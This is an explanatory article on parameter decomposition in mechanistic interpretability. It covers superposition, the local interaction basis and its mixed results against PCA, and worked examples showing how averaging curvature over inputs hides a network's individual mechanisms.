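# Per-input sparse parameter decomposition and the limits of data-averaged curvature bases

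## What does it mean to split a network's weights into mechanisms?

Parameter decomposition methods write a trained neural network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces and try to make each piece do one job. Researchers call a part of the network's learned algorithm that does one job a mechanism. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover that algorithm from the network's weights.

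Much of the work comes from one group of researchers, first at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and later at the interpretability company Goodfire. In 2024 they used matrices averaged over a dataset to look for a network's natural units, a method called the local interaction basis. From 2025 they developed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and then stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which look for parts such that the network needs only a few of them to process any one input. Some linear algebra explains how the two approaches differ.

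### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The values at one layer are its activations, one number for each neuron, and they can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. To compute the next layer, the network multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if the activations are (3, 1) and a neuron in the next layer has weights 2 and −4 and no bias, its sum is 6 − 4 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the activations are (1, 3), the sum is 2 − 12 = −10, which ReLU replaces with zero. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

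We can also write all of a network's weights as one long vector. Two matrices of four weights each give a vector of eight numbers, which is a point in an eight-dimensional parameter space. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the paper that introduced APD, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for mechanisms in that space. They argue that training adjusts this vector step by step, so whatever training builds must be somewhere in it. The full vector does everything the network does and the zero vector does nothing, so a mechanism should be a vector that does part of what the network does.

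### Why a neuron is a poor unit

Braun and colleagues argue that dividing a network into neurons, the obvious choice, would give a perfectly accurate but needlessly long description. They add that many of the neurons would be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) recalls an example from neuroscience, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which also responded to pictures of her co-star Lisa Kudrow. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that larger units, such as whole layers and the attention heads that move information between positions in a text, do not always match single computations either.

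A leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, in directions that are not orthogonal (at right angles). A feature here is a property of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in a network small enough to draw. Five feature values, the list x, pass through a layer of only two dimensions, and the network has to restore them on the other side:

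h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W is a matrix with two rows and five columns, and Wᵀ is its transpose. Each column of W is a vector in the plane that represents one feature. When the features are always present, the trained network represents only the two most important ones, with vectors at right angles. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network represents four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it represents all five, and their vectors point to the corners of a pentagon.

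An idealised pentagon, with arrows of length one, shows why it matters so much that features are usually absent. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with value 1. Multiplying by Wᵀ compares the stored point with every arrow and gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The 0.31s are interference. A bias of −0.31 cancels them, and ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. This leaves feature 1 at 0.69, which rescaling W and b can bring back to 1. Now suppose features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, are both present with value 1. Each gets 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is less than the 0.31 that the bias subtracts, so ReLU sets both to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent from the input, gets 0.62 and stays positive after the bias. The scheme therefore works only if such collisions are rare.

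The five arrows are overcomplete, meaning there are more of them than the plane has dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that if the directions are well spread, a layer of *d* neurons can with high probability preserve which of *n* features are active, as long as the expected number of active features is at most on the order of *d*/log *n*. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks. Four years later, Ivanitskiy and colleagues write that there is ample evidence for superposition in trained models.

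### Cutting a matrix into pieces

If neurons are not suitable units, we can split the weight matrices in other ways. The simplest piece is a rank-one matrix, which reads from one direction and writes to another. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) reads along (1, 2) and writes along (2, 1). It adds the first entry of the input to twice the second, then multiplies (2, 1) by the result. The input (3, 1) gives the number 5 and the output (10, 5). The input (2, −1) gives the number 0 and the output (0, 0), so on that input we could delete the matrix without changing anything later in the network. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to it, and it cannot exceed the number of rows or columns.

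An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. Diagonalizing a matrix means finding such directions and using them as the axes.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. The pieces' reading directions are at right angles to one another, and so are their writing directions. Each piece has a strength, called its singular value. For the matrix just given, one piece has 1.5 in all four places and strength 3. The other has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) and strength 1. Each weight is the sum of the matching entries in the two pieces: the 2s are 1.5 + 0.5, and the 1s are 1.5 − 0.5. A piece in this sense is therefore not a subset of the weights, although Bushnaq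 and colleagues use that word in the 2026 paper and admit that they use it loosely.

Principal component analysis (PCA) applies the same idea to data. It finds the directions along which activations vary most by multiplying each activation vector by its own transpose, averaging the resulting matrices over the dataset and diagonalizing the average. For example, the four activations (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) give an average matrix with rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 4, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1, so most of the variation is along (1, 1).

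PCA and the SVD can't give a separate piece for each feature in superposition because they return too few pieces. The pentagon network stores five features in a two-dimensional layer, where PCA returns two directions and the SVD of W returns at most two pieces. Braun and colleagues instead propose splitting W into five matrices, each of which keeps one column of W and has zeros elsewhere. Each matrix has rank one, since it reads one feature and writes that feature's arrow, and the five add up to W exactly. When only one feature is active, its matrix alone gives almost the same output as W. They consider these five matrices reasonable candidates for the network's true mechanisms.

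When there can be more pieces than the rank, infinitely many sets of pieces have the right sum. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) allows the extra pieces so that its method can find computations in superposition. Choosing the right set therefore requires another criterion besides the sum, and the candidate criteria start from which weights the output depends on.

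### Sensitivity and degeneracy

The standard measure of dependence is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each later value changes with each earlier value on one input. Suppose a layer has activations a₁ and a₂, and the network's two outputs are 3·ReLU(a₁) and 4·ReLU(a₁). When a₁ is 2, the Jacobian J has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). Raising a₁ by 0.1 moves the outputs by 0.3 and 0.4, a distance of 0.5 by Pythagoras' theorem. Raising a₂ changes neither output.

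A small change v moves the outputs by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian. The squared length of that movement is vᵀJᵀJv, so JᵀJ measures how sensitive the outputs are to a change in each direction. In the example, JᵀJ has rows (25, 0) and (0, 0), so a change of 0.1 in the first direction gives a squared movement of 25 × 0.1² = 0.5². The eigenvectors of JᵀJ with large eigenvalues are the directions in which a small change moves the outputs furthest. JᵀJ depends on the input. When a₁ is −2, ReLU returns zero and still returns zero after a small change, so every entry of the Jacobian is zero. Averaging JᵀJ over the two inputs gives 12.5 in the top-left entry, where one input had 25 and the other had 0. An average of JᵀJ over inputs is called an averaged-curvature matrix.

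*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) calls a network degenerate when many different settings of its parameters implement the same function, which is the term for zero sensitivity when it concerns weights. Every ReLU network is degenerate to some extent, because doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. Other degeneracies depend on the data. If two activations are equal on every input in the dataset, a neuron that reads them with weights (1, 0) computes the same value as one with weights (0, 1) or (5, −4).

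To find free directions, in which the weights can change without affecting the outputs, Bushnaq and colleagues average the squared difference between the altered and original networks' outputs over the dataset. This loss has its minimum, zero, at the original weights. Its slope there is also zero, so they use its curvature, which is given by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Every free direction is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. The converse is false, because a loss of w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0 but still rises when w changes.

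The same paper writes the slope of an output with respect to one weight as the product of the activation entering the weight and the Jacobian from that point to the output. If either factor is zero, the weight is idle to first order. The earlier rank-one matrix that mapped (2, −1) to zero is an example of the first factor being zero, and the inactive ReLU is an example of the second.

### The whole dataset or one input

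Whether a direction in weight space is degenerate depends on the inputs. An average of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so a weight change that leaves the average squared difference in the network's output at zero has no effect on any input in the dataset. But a direction can have no effect on nearly all inputs and still be essential for the rest.

Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single mechanism. The weights involved may be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but together they form one vector in parameter space. On an input that requires the fact, changing the weights along this vector changes the output. On an input about the boiling point of water, shrinking the vector to zero should leave the output unchanged. The direction is then degenerate on the second input but not on the first,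 so it is not degenerate over any dataset that contains both.

This is a thought experiment, and the paper does not show such a vector in a real language model. Lee Sharkey, a co-author, gave an everyday version in his interview with Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. Removing a car's brakes while it is cruising would not change the drive, so the brakes are degenerate at that moment, but not when the driver needs to stop.

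SPD defines causal importance in terms of ablation, which means shrinking or removing a component to see whether the output changes. Bushnaq and colleagues call a component causally unimportant on a given input if it can be ablated there by any amount without changing the output. Measures of degeneracy over part of the data existed before APD, but someone had to choose that part first. Braun and colleagues want the method itself to identify the inputs on which each direction has no effect on the output.

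Splitting a network's weights into mechanisms presupposes that the network is modular, with different parts at work on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that if every mechanism did the same amount of work on every input, there would be no separable parts to find. They add that one must first accept that mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models. Sharkey told Filan that he was undecided whether a network has one true decomposition or only a shortest and simplest description.

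The local interaction basis derives a network's units from activations and sensitivities averaged over the data, while APD and SPD train the units so that each input needs only a few of them.

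## How does the local interaction basis work, and how well did it do?

The local interaction basis (LIB) came out of the paper on degeneracy, in which Bushnaq and colleagues study free directions, the changes to a network's weights that don't affect its outputs. They think these directions are a central reason why networks are hard to interpret, because if many settings of the weights implement the same function, part of what we see in any one setting is arbitrary. They therefore propose the interaction basis, a description of the network meant to stay the same under such changes. A basis is a set of directions that serve as axes, one for each dimension of the space. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) then developed the proposal into LIB in *The Local Interaction Basis* and tested it on two kinds of toy model and two language models.

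The theory also draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning that predicts that training favours degenerate solutions and that these do better on new data. In the simplest case, a network with N weights and F free directions has N − F effective parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description without degeneracy would need exactly that many numbers.

### Where free directions come from

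Bushnaq and colleagues identify three causes of free directions, without claiming the list is complete. One is linear dependence among a layer's activations, meaning that some fixed weighted sum of them is zero on every input, as with the two equal activations described earlier. This gives one free direction for each neuron in the next layer, because each neuron's incoming weights can change along the dependency without affecting its output. The dependency may hold on the training data and fail elsewhere, but they reply that training often penalises large weights, which pushes the weights along an unused direction towards zero.

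The derivatives of the outputs can be linearly dependent too. Suppose the outputs depend only on the total of two neurons' sums on every input. Raising one sum and lowering the other by the same amount then has no effect, so the weights into the two neurons can change by equal and opposite amounts. This gives one direction of zero curvature for each activation in the previous layer. In general, though, moving in a direction of zero curvature can still change the loss, as with the loss w⁴ at w = 0.

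The remaining cause is synchronised neurons, which are ReLU neurons that fire on exactly the same inputs. Together they act like a linear map that switches on and off. We can mix their incoming weights with an invertible matrix and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights, as long as no neuron starts or stops firing on any input. A block of three synchronised neurons has up to nine free directions, three of which are the rescalings that every ReLU network allows.

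Removing degeneracy should also reduce the number of interactions between adjacent layers. Bushnaq and colleagues show that for a ReLU network, one can choose new weights and axes so that each free direction from dependent activations or synchronised neurons eliminates at least one such interaction. This construction is awkward to use in trained networks, where the dependencies are only approximate, so they offer the interaction basis as a practical alternative. It handles dependent activations and dependent derivatives, but not synchronised neurons.

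### From the curvature of the loss to a basis

The derivation starts from the Hessian of the loss that compares an altered network with the original. For the weight from activation j to neuron i, the slope of output k is again a product, f_j · J_ki, of the activation and the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron's sum. For two weights in the same layer, the entry of the Hessian is, up to a constant factor, an average of products of such slopes:

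H(ij, i′j′) = average over inputs of [ f_j f_j′ · Σₖ J_ki J_ki′ ].

This matrix is very large. A single weight matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 350 billion entries. Bushnaq and colleagues simplify it with two assumptions. They suppose that each eigenvector lies mostly within one layer, and that one can average the activations and the derivatives separately. The Hessian of a layer then breaks up into two small matrices:

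H(ij, i′j′) ≈ G_jj′ · K_ii′,

where G is the average of f fᵀ and K is the average of JᵀJ.

Averaging activations and derivatives separately can give the wrong result. If an activation is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, while the derivative is 0 on the first half and 1 on the rest, their product, the slope, is always 0. The true average of its square is also 0, but the approximation gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Bushnaq and colleagues call both assumptions strong, although they cite earlier work by Martens and Grosse that tested them in small networks.

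G describes how a layer's activations vary, while K describes how the outputs respond to the sums in the next layer. To compare the two in one space, the method carries the derivatives back through the weight matrix to the layer's activations. This gives a third matrix, M, the average of JᵀJ with J now taken with respect to those activations. The interaction basis is the basis in which G and M are both diagonal.

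M is a matrix of averaged curvature with respect to activations, not weights. The argument starts from free directions in parameter space, but it produces new axes for each layer's activations. Neither the interaction basis nor LIB splits the weight vector into components.

We get the same basis, up to reflections of its axes, even if we apply an invertible linear map to a layer's activations and undo it in the next weight matrix, as long as M has no repeated eigenvalues. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that in a network without nonlinearities, the local version makes the connections between layers diagonal, so each feature feeds exactly one feature in the next layer. They do not know whether it simplifies the connections in nonlinear networks equally well.

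### The LIB algorithm

LIB starts with PCA on each layer's activations f, after subtracting their mean f̄ over the dataset. The averaged matrix that PCA diagonalizes is called a Gram matrix:

G = average of (f − f̄)(f − f̄)ᵀ = UᵀDU.

The rows of U are the eigenvectors of G, and the diagonal matrix D holds the eigenvalues. LIB rotates the activations onto these eigenvectors, drops the directions along which they hardly vary (by default, those with values below 10⁻¹⁵) and divides each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue:

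f̃ = (√D)⁺ U (f − f̄).

The sign ⁺ means taking the reciprocal of each non-zero entry and leaving zeros unchanged. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance one, so this step is called whitening. Any further rotation keeps them uncorrelated, so a different criterion can determine the rotation.

That criterion is the effect on the next layer. For each input x, the algorithm computes the Jacobian J(x), the derivatives of the next layer's LIB features with respect to f̃. It then stacks the Jacobians of all inputs on top of one another. With 1,000 inputs and 60 features in the next layer, the stack has 60,000 rows and one column for each coordinate of f̃. LIB takes the stack's right singular vectors, which are the reading directions of its SVD. In practice nobody has to decompose the tall stack. Its transpose times itself is the sum of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over all inputs, and the eigenvectors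 of that small matrix are the same directions:

M = average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) = VᵀΛV.

LIB rotates onto the rows of V and drops directions with eigenvalues near zero, because the next layer barely responds to them on any input. It multiplies each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, which makes a feature larger the more the next layer depends on it:

f̂ = √Λ V f̃ = √Λ V (√D)⁺ U (f − f̄).

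J(x) depends on the LIB features of the next layer, so the algorithm has to start at the last layer and work backwards one layer at a time. At the last layer, it only centres the activations and rotates them onto their PCA axes, without rescaling.

The four activations from the earlier PCA example, (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), show how LIB can differ from PCA. Suppose the last layer has a single value, a₁ − a₂. PCA ranks the direction (1, 1) first because it has four times the variance of (1, −1), but moving along (1, 1) doesn't change a₁ − a₂. The derivative of a₁ − a₂ with respect to the whitened coordinate along (1, −1) is √2 on every input, so M has eigenvalues 0 and 2. LIB drops (1, 1) and multiplies the other coordinate by √2. On the four inputs this gives 0, 0, 2 and −2, which are the values of a₁ − a₂.

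The Jacobian in this example is the same on every input, but in a ReLU network it varies, and M keeps only an average. Bushnaq and colleagues note that on a single input, the SVD of the Jacobian always gives the sparsest interactions. For a dataset, they guessed that the SVD of the whole stack would give the best basis, but they have not proven that it always gives the sparsest interactions.

The earlier version of the method, called the global interaction basis, differs from LIB only in the Jacobian. It uses derivatives of the final layer's features, as the theory paper does, while LIB uses derivatives of the next layer's features. The two gave similar results, and the team continued with LIB because it takes less compute.

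Language models needed some adjustments because they are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention layers and MLP layers (ordinary fully connected layers that work on each position separately) both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. LIB requires each layer to be a function of the one before, so the team joined the residual stream and whatever the network computes alongside it into one long vector. They also made the variance used in layer normalisation a separate feature, since otherwise every feature would seem to interact with every other. To avoid computing derivatives for every pair of positions, they gave the positions random signs and took derivatives of the sum. The errors this introduces cancel on average.

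### Measuring the interactions

A basis helps a researcher if each feature affects only a few features in the next layer. To measure this, Bushnaq and colleagues draw a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges show how strongly features in adjacent layers interact. For each input, they compute the strength with integrated gradients, which multiplies the earlier feature's value by the average slope of the later feature with respect to it, as all the activations in the earlier layer go from zero to their actual values. Each edge's weight is the root mean square of these strengths over the dataset, because positive and negative influences could cancel in a plain average.

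They then ablate edges. To remove the edge from feature j to feature i, they compute feature i with j set to zero, compute all the other features with j left in place, and run the rest of the network on the combined result. They delete the weakest edges first and search for the smallest number of remaining edges that keeps the network's performance above a threshold. The fewer edges the network needs, the sparser its interactions. The test depends on edge strength being a good guide to importance, because otherwise they could delete an important edge early.

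They also looked for modules, groups of features that interact mainly with each other. The degeneracy paper gives a heuristic reason to expect them. If the loss is w₁²w₂², either weight can change freely while the other is zero, but changing both raises the loss. The free directions of separate modules can't interfere in this way, so modular networks should tend to have more freedom, and training should favour them. Bushnaq and colleagues stress that the argument could fail in practice, for example if no modular network has low loss. From a rough estimate of how connections reduce this freedom, they conclude that connections should be measured by the logarithm of their strength. The LIB experiments therefore used the logarithms of the edge strengths as input to the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in graphs.

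The baseline in every test is PCA, which LIB was meant to improve on.

### Modular addition

The first toy model is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers, x and y, modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five such networks from different random seeds, and all five reached 100% accuracy. Earlier research found that these networks tend to solve the task by turning the numbers into waves of a few frequencies and combining them into cosines of x + y. We therefore expect a good basis to find features that each follow one frequency and matter for the answer.

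LIB was better than PCA at leaving out irrelevant features. In the last layer before the output projection, PCA returned many features with no connection to the output, and LIB did not. The paper calls this failure trivial in a sense, since one could run PCA after the projection instead. The layer between attention and the MLP is a fairer test, because information that no later layer uses can still be present there. Among the first 25 features in each network, about 14 PCA features and 3 LIB features appeared irrelevant, in total across the five seeds. The researchers identified these by eye, looking for features with incoming but no outgoing edges, and expected some false positives. Six of PCA's irrelevant features came from a single seed.

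LIB's features were not clearly purer than PCA's. Among the ten most important features in each layer, totaled over all five seeds, LIB had 74 for which a single frequency term explains more than 90% of the variance, and PCA had 68. LIB's lead came entirely from one seed, where it had 13 such features and PCA had 5. Across the other four seeds, PCA was slightly ahead, with 63 against 61.

The edge tests also gave mixed results. To keep accuracy above 99.9%, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP it needed fewer in three and more in two. In the one network with reported results for both LIB and the global basis, LIB needed 133 edges across attention and the global basis needed 131, while both needed 82 across the MLP. Using next-layer rather than final-layer derivatives therefore made almost no difference in that network.

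In the simplest network, the modules mostly separated the main frequencies. The researchers say they picked this example for its clarity, and they had also tuned the setting that controls how finely the algorithm divides the graph. The modules were less clear in the other networks, and the researchers conclude that their modularity method is not reliable.

### CIFAR-10

The results were better on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Bushnaq and colleagues again trained five networks, each fully connected with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. In every layer and for every seed, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough.

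LIB also found a direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles. AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen vehicle scores higher than a randomly chosen animal, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The LIB direction in the final layer has an AUROC of 0.932, close to the 0.946 of the network's own outputs summed over the animal and vehicle classes. PCA spreads the distinction over several directions.

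The labels animal and vehicle explain only 54% of the variance along this direction, so the rest might be noise, or the direction might have a second function. As a test, replacing its value on each image with the average for the correct category (animal or vehicle) raised accuracy on the ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some gain is expected because the correction uses the right answer, but it could only help if the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

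CIFAR-10 is an easy case for this kind of method. The networks reached only 46.6% to 48.4% accuracy, not far above the 41% of a linear classifier on the pixels. According to the paper, they probably rely on crude cues such as hue and brightness rather than on relations between neighbouring pixels.

### Language models

Bushnaq and colleagues then applied LIB to GPT2-small, a language model with 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream, and to TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model trained on children's stories, with 8 layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream.

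The first four LIB directions in GPT2-small were interpretable, and all of them track token position. One marks the first position, another rises steadily with position, and the other two rise and fall in waves. Position explains about 97% of the variance in these four directions. PCA found very similar directions, so the Jacobian step added nothing here.

The remaining directions were mostly unclear. One activates most strongly on the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Nugent" and "Tupperware", but also on text that doesn't fit this pattern. Another activates most strongly on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explains the texts that activate it moderately. Of three further directions chosen at random, two had no clear interpretation. The third had negative values on words about watching, but this reading did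 not fit its other values. The authors found PCA's directions comparably hard to read. A footnote gives their subjective impression that the features found by sparse autoencoders are easier to interpret than LIB's. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from an overcomplete list.

The interaction graph was no clearer. As expected, the positional features influenced most of what attention produced, but the other edges across attention and MLP layers were dense and mostly hard to interpret. The graph showed no evidence of modules.

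For the edge test, they allowed the model's prediction loss to rise by 0.1, a fairly large and admittedly arbitrary amount. In GPT2-small, they could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in either basis. LIB had a slight and noisy advantage in some early attention layers and most MLP layers. In TinyStories-1M, LIB was sparser than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. Apollo Research's *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), a short summary of both papers, is more pessimistic. It describes the gain in sparsity as slight for TinyStories-1M and absent for GPT2-small, and calls the work "mostly a negative result".

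The LIB paper suggests that LIB may have done better on TinyStories-1M than on GPT2-small either because it works better on the smaller model or because the Jacobians were computed on more data, 10 million tokens rather than 512,000. The researchers decided against a larger run on GPT2-small because, even if it let them remove 90% of the edges instead of 80%, LIB would probably still not allow a different kind of interpretability work. LIB's features were no easier to interpret than PCA's in either model.

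### Why the authors think it failed

LIB gives each layer at most as many features as the layer has dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues speculate that such a linear, non-overcomplete basis is not enough for language models. If a layer stores features in superposition, LIB returns too few directions, as PCA does for the pentagon network.

The team had made this assumption deliberately. When they began, they saw two possible reasons why neurons respond to unrelated things. One was superposition, which work on sparse autoencoders was already pursuing. The other was that a layer holds no more features than dimensions, but the features lie along axes that don't line up with neurons. Apollo Research explains that the team wanted the simplest version of the theory and a bet that didn't depend on the same assumption as other research in the field.

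In the comments on *The Local Interaction Basis*, Apollo Research's summary on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether saturated softmaxes were another possible cause. A softmax turns attention scores into proportions. When nearly all the weight falls on one position, small changes to the scores have almost no effect, so a derivative could miss an important connection. The reply was that this was unlikely, because gradients taken along a whole path from a baseline had given qualitatively similar results. The explanation offered instead was that the representations are sparse and overcomplete.

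The diagnosis is plausible, but the LIB experiments do not test it. They include no overcomplete version of the method, so they cannot separate the effect of this assumption from the effects of LIB's others, such as averaging activations and derivatives separately or choosing one set of axes for the whole dataset. The degeneracy paper had already said that a basis without the independence assumptions might have to be overcomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues ended by proposing to extend LIB to overcomplete bases using sparse coding. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later tried a related idea, adding a penalty on the Jacobian between the features of two sparse autoencoders.

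## What is lost when curvature is averaged over inputs?

LIB averages the curvature from all inputs into one matrix per layer and uses that matrix's eigenvectors as the layer's features. From the LIB experiments, we can't separate the effect of this averaging from the effect of allowing only one feature per dimension. We can separate them using small constructed networks, because we know their mechanisms in advance and can check whether the eigenvectors match. The worked examples below are our own calculations, not results from the papers.

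### One Jacobian and many

For a single input, the SVD of the Jacobian gives the sparsest interactions. If we use its reading directions as axes for the current layer and its writing directions as axes for the next, the Jacobian becomes diagonal, so each feature affects at most one feature in the next layer. A Jacobian of rank r then has r non-zero entries. No choice of axes can give fewer, because a matrix with fewer than r non-zero entries has rank below r.

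A dataset of 1,000 inputs has 1,000 Jacobians, each with its own reading directions, but LIB must use one set of axes for the layer. The Jacobians form a three-dimensional table, with one dimension for the inputs and one for each of the two layers' features. LIB flattens this table into the tall stack described earlier. This step is inspired by higher-order SVD, which extends the SVD to such tables. Bushnaq and colleagues call the resulting axes "a guess".

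The LIB paper also compares the procedure to an uncentred PCA of all the rows of all the Jacobians. Each row is the gradient of one feature in the next layer on one input. PCA finds the direction that best fits all these gradients together. If half of them point one way and half another, that direction can lie between the two groups, even though no gradient points that way.

### Two mechanisms at 60 degrees

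Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the network has one output. On half the inputs the output equals a₁, and on the other half it equals 0.5a₁ + 0.87a₂. The Jacobian is (1, 0) on the first half and (0.5, 0.87) on the second. These unit vectors, at 0° and 60°, are the two mechanisms' reading directions.

JᵀJ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) on the first half of the inputs, and rows (0.25, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.75) on the second half. The average has rows (0.625, 0.217) and (0.217, 0.375). Its eigenvectors lie at 30° and 120°, with eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25.

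The eigenvector at 30° is the sum of the two mechanisms' directions, rescaled to length one, and the one at 120° is their difference, so neither is itself a mechanism. A change along either eigenvector alters the output on every input, although the output on any input depends on only one mechanism. Superposition does not cause this mixing, because there are two dimensions for the two mechanisms.

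No further processing of the averaged matrix could fix this. Suppose another network's output depends on the 30° direction for three quarters of the inputs and on the 120° direction for the rest. Its averaged matrix is exactly the same, but in this network the eigenvectors are the mechanisms. We therefore can't tell from the matrix alone which of the two networks we have.

When the network uses one mechanism more often than another, the eigenvectors match the common mechanism better than the rare one. If it uses the 0° mechanism on 90% of inputs and the 60° mechanism on 10%, the eigenvectors point at about 3° and 93°. The first is only about 3° from the common mechanism, but the rare mechanism is about 33° from the nearest eigenvector. A researcher who checked only the strongest direction would think the method had worked.

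LIB whitens the activations before it averages, which can change these angles. After whitening, the cosine of the angle between two reading directions equals the correlation, over the whole dataset, between the values the mechanisms read. Whitening therefore removes the overlap only if those values are uncorrelated. If they have variance one and a correlation of 0.5, the example describes LIB's second step, ignoring whatever part of the network switches between the mechanisms.

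LIB's edge test would not reveal the problem either. With the mechanisms' two readings as features, the interaction graph has two edges into the output, and each input uses one of them. With the eigenvectors as axes, the graph also has two edges, but every input uses both. The test deletes an edge for all inputs at once, so it counts the edges needed across the dataset rather than those needed for one input.

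The edge weights are also averaged over inputs, using the root mean square. An edge with strength 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere has a root mean square of 0.1, the same as an edge with strength 0.1 on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the root mean square as the simplest option and leave open whether another kind of average would be better.

### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon network adds superposition by placing five arrows of length one 72° apart in a two-dimensional layer. Suppose exactly one feature is active on each input, always with value 1, and all five features are equally common. Suppose also that only the active feature's own output gets through the ReLU.

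When feature k is active, the layer's activations are arrow k. The gradient of output k with respect to the layer is also arrow k, and the other four outputs have zero gradient. JᵀJ on this input therefore has rank one, and its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is arrow k. Collecting this eigenvector from each of the five kinds of input would give us all five features.

LIB averages over the inputs instead. The five arrows sum to zero, so centring the activations changes nothing, and the Gram matrix G is 0.5 times the identity matrix. Whitening multiplies both coordinates by √2, which divides every gradient by √2. The averaged-curvature matrix M is then 0.25 times the identity matrix. Each matrix stretches all directions by the same factor, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector of both.

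LIB can therefore return only two perpendicular axes, and their orientation is arbitrary. In practice, rounding errors or small imbalances in the sample would determine the orientation. Bushnaq and colleagues note in the degeneracy paper that when M has equal eigenvalues, the interaction basis is unique only up to rotations and reflections within the space of directions that share an eigenvalue, which here is the whole layer.

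Breaking the tie doesn't help much. If feature 1 is twice as common as each of the others, LIB's axes lie at 0° and 90°. The 0° axis matches feature 1, but the 90° axis matches none of the other four features, the nearest of which are 18° away from it.

### Two separate faults

The pentagon network shows two faults in the method that are easy to confuse. Averaging discards information about which directions mattered on which inputs. The limit on the number of directions restricts the answer no matter how much information is available.

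Two perpendicular arrows, three arrows 120° apart and five arrows 72° apart all give the same matrix M if the arrows within each set are equally common and all the arrows have the same length. Averaging alone therefore prevents a method that has only M from determining how many directions to return or where they should point, even if it can return any number of them.

Now suppose we keep a separate matrix for every input, as some methods do, but must still describe the layer with two axes. No two of the five arrows are at right angles, so a perpendicular pair of axes can match at most one feature. If the axes don't have to be perpendicular, they can match two features. On inputs with any of the remaining features, the output depends on both axes.

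The published explanations of LIB's failure mention only the limited number of dimensions. The pentagon example supports them, but the two-mechanism example shows that averaging can do damage even when there are enough dimensions for every feature. Either problem, or both, could explain LIB's language model results.

Even with a separate matrix for each input, a single matrix may not reveal the individual mechanisms. Suppose two perpendicular mechanisms, at 0° and 90°, feed the same output. Both are active on half the inputs, and only the 0° mechanism is active on the other half. When both are active, the gradient is the sum of their directions, so the only eigenvector of JᵀJ with a non-zero eigenvalue is at 45°, which matches neither mechanism. The average over all inputs has eigenvectors at about 32° and 122°. To find the two mechanisms, we have to compare inputs on which different mechanisms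 are active.

### The same network in parameter space

The pentagon has five features, more than the layer's two dimensions but fewer than its ten weights. These weights form the matrix W, which maps the five inputs into the layer. W has two rows and five columns, so it is a point in a ten-dimensional parameter space. We can ask how sensitive the outputs are to these weights while holding the second step, multiplication by Wᵀ, fixed.

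A weight's slope is the input that enters it times the gradient at its other end. When only feature k is active, every other input is zero, so only the weights in column k have non-zero slopes. Those slopes are the two coordinates of arrow k, so the gradient matrix has arrow k in column k and zeros everywhere else. Braun and colleagues proposed this same matrix as the mechanism for feature k.

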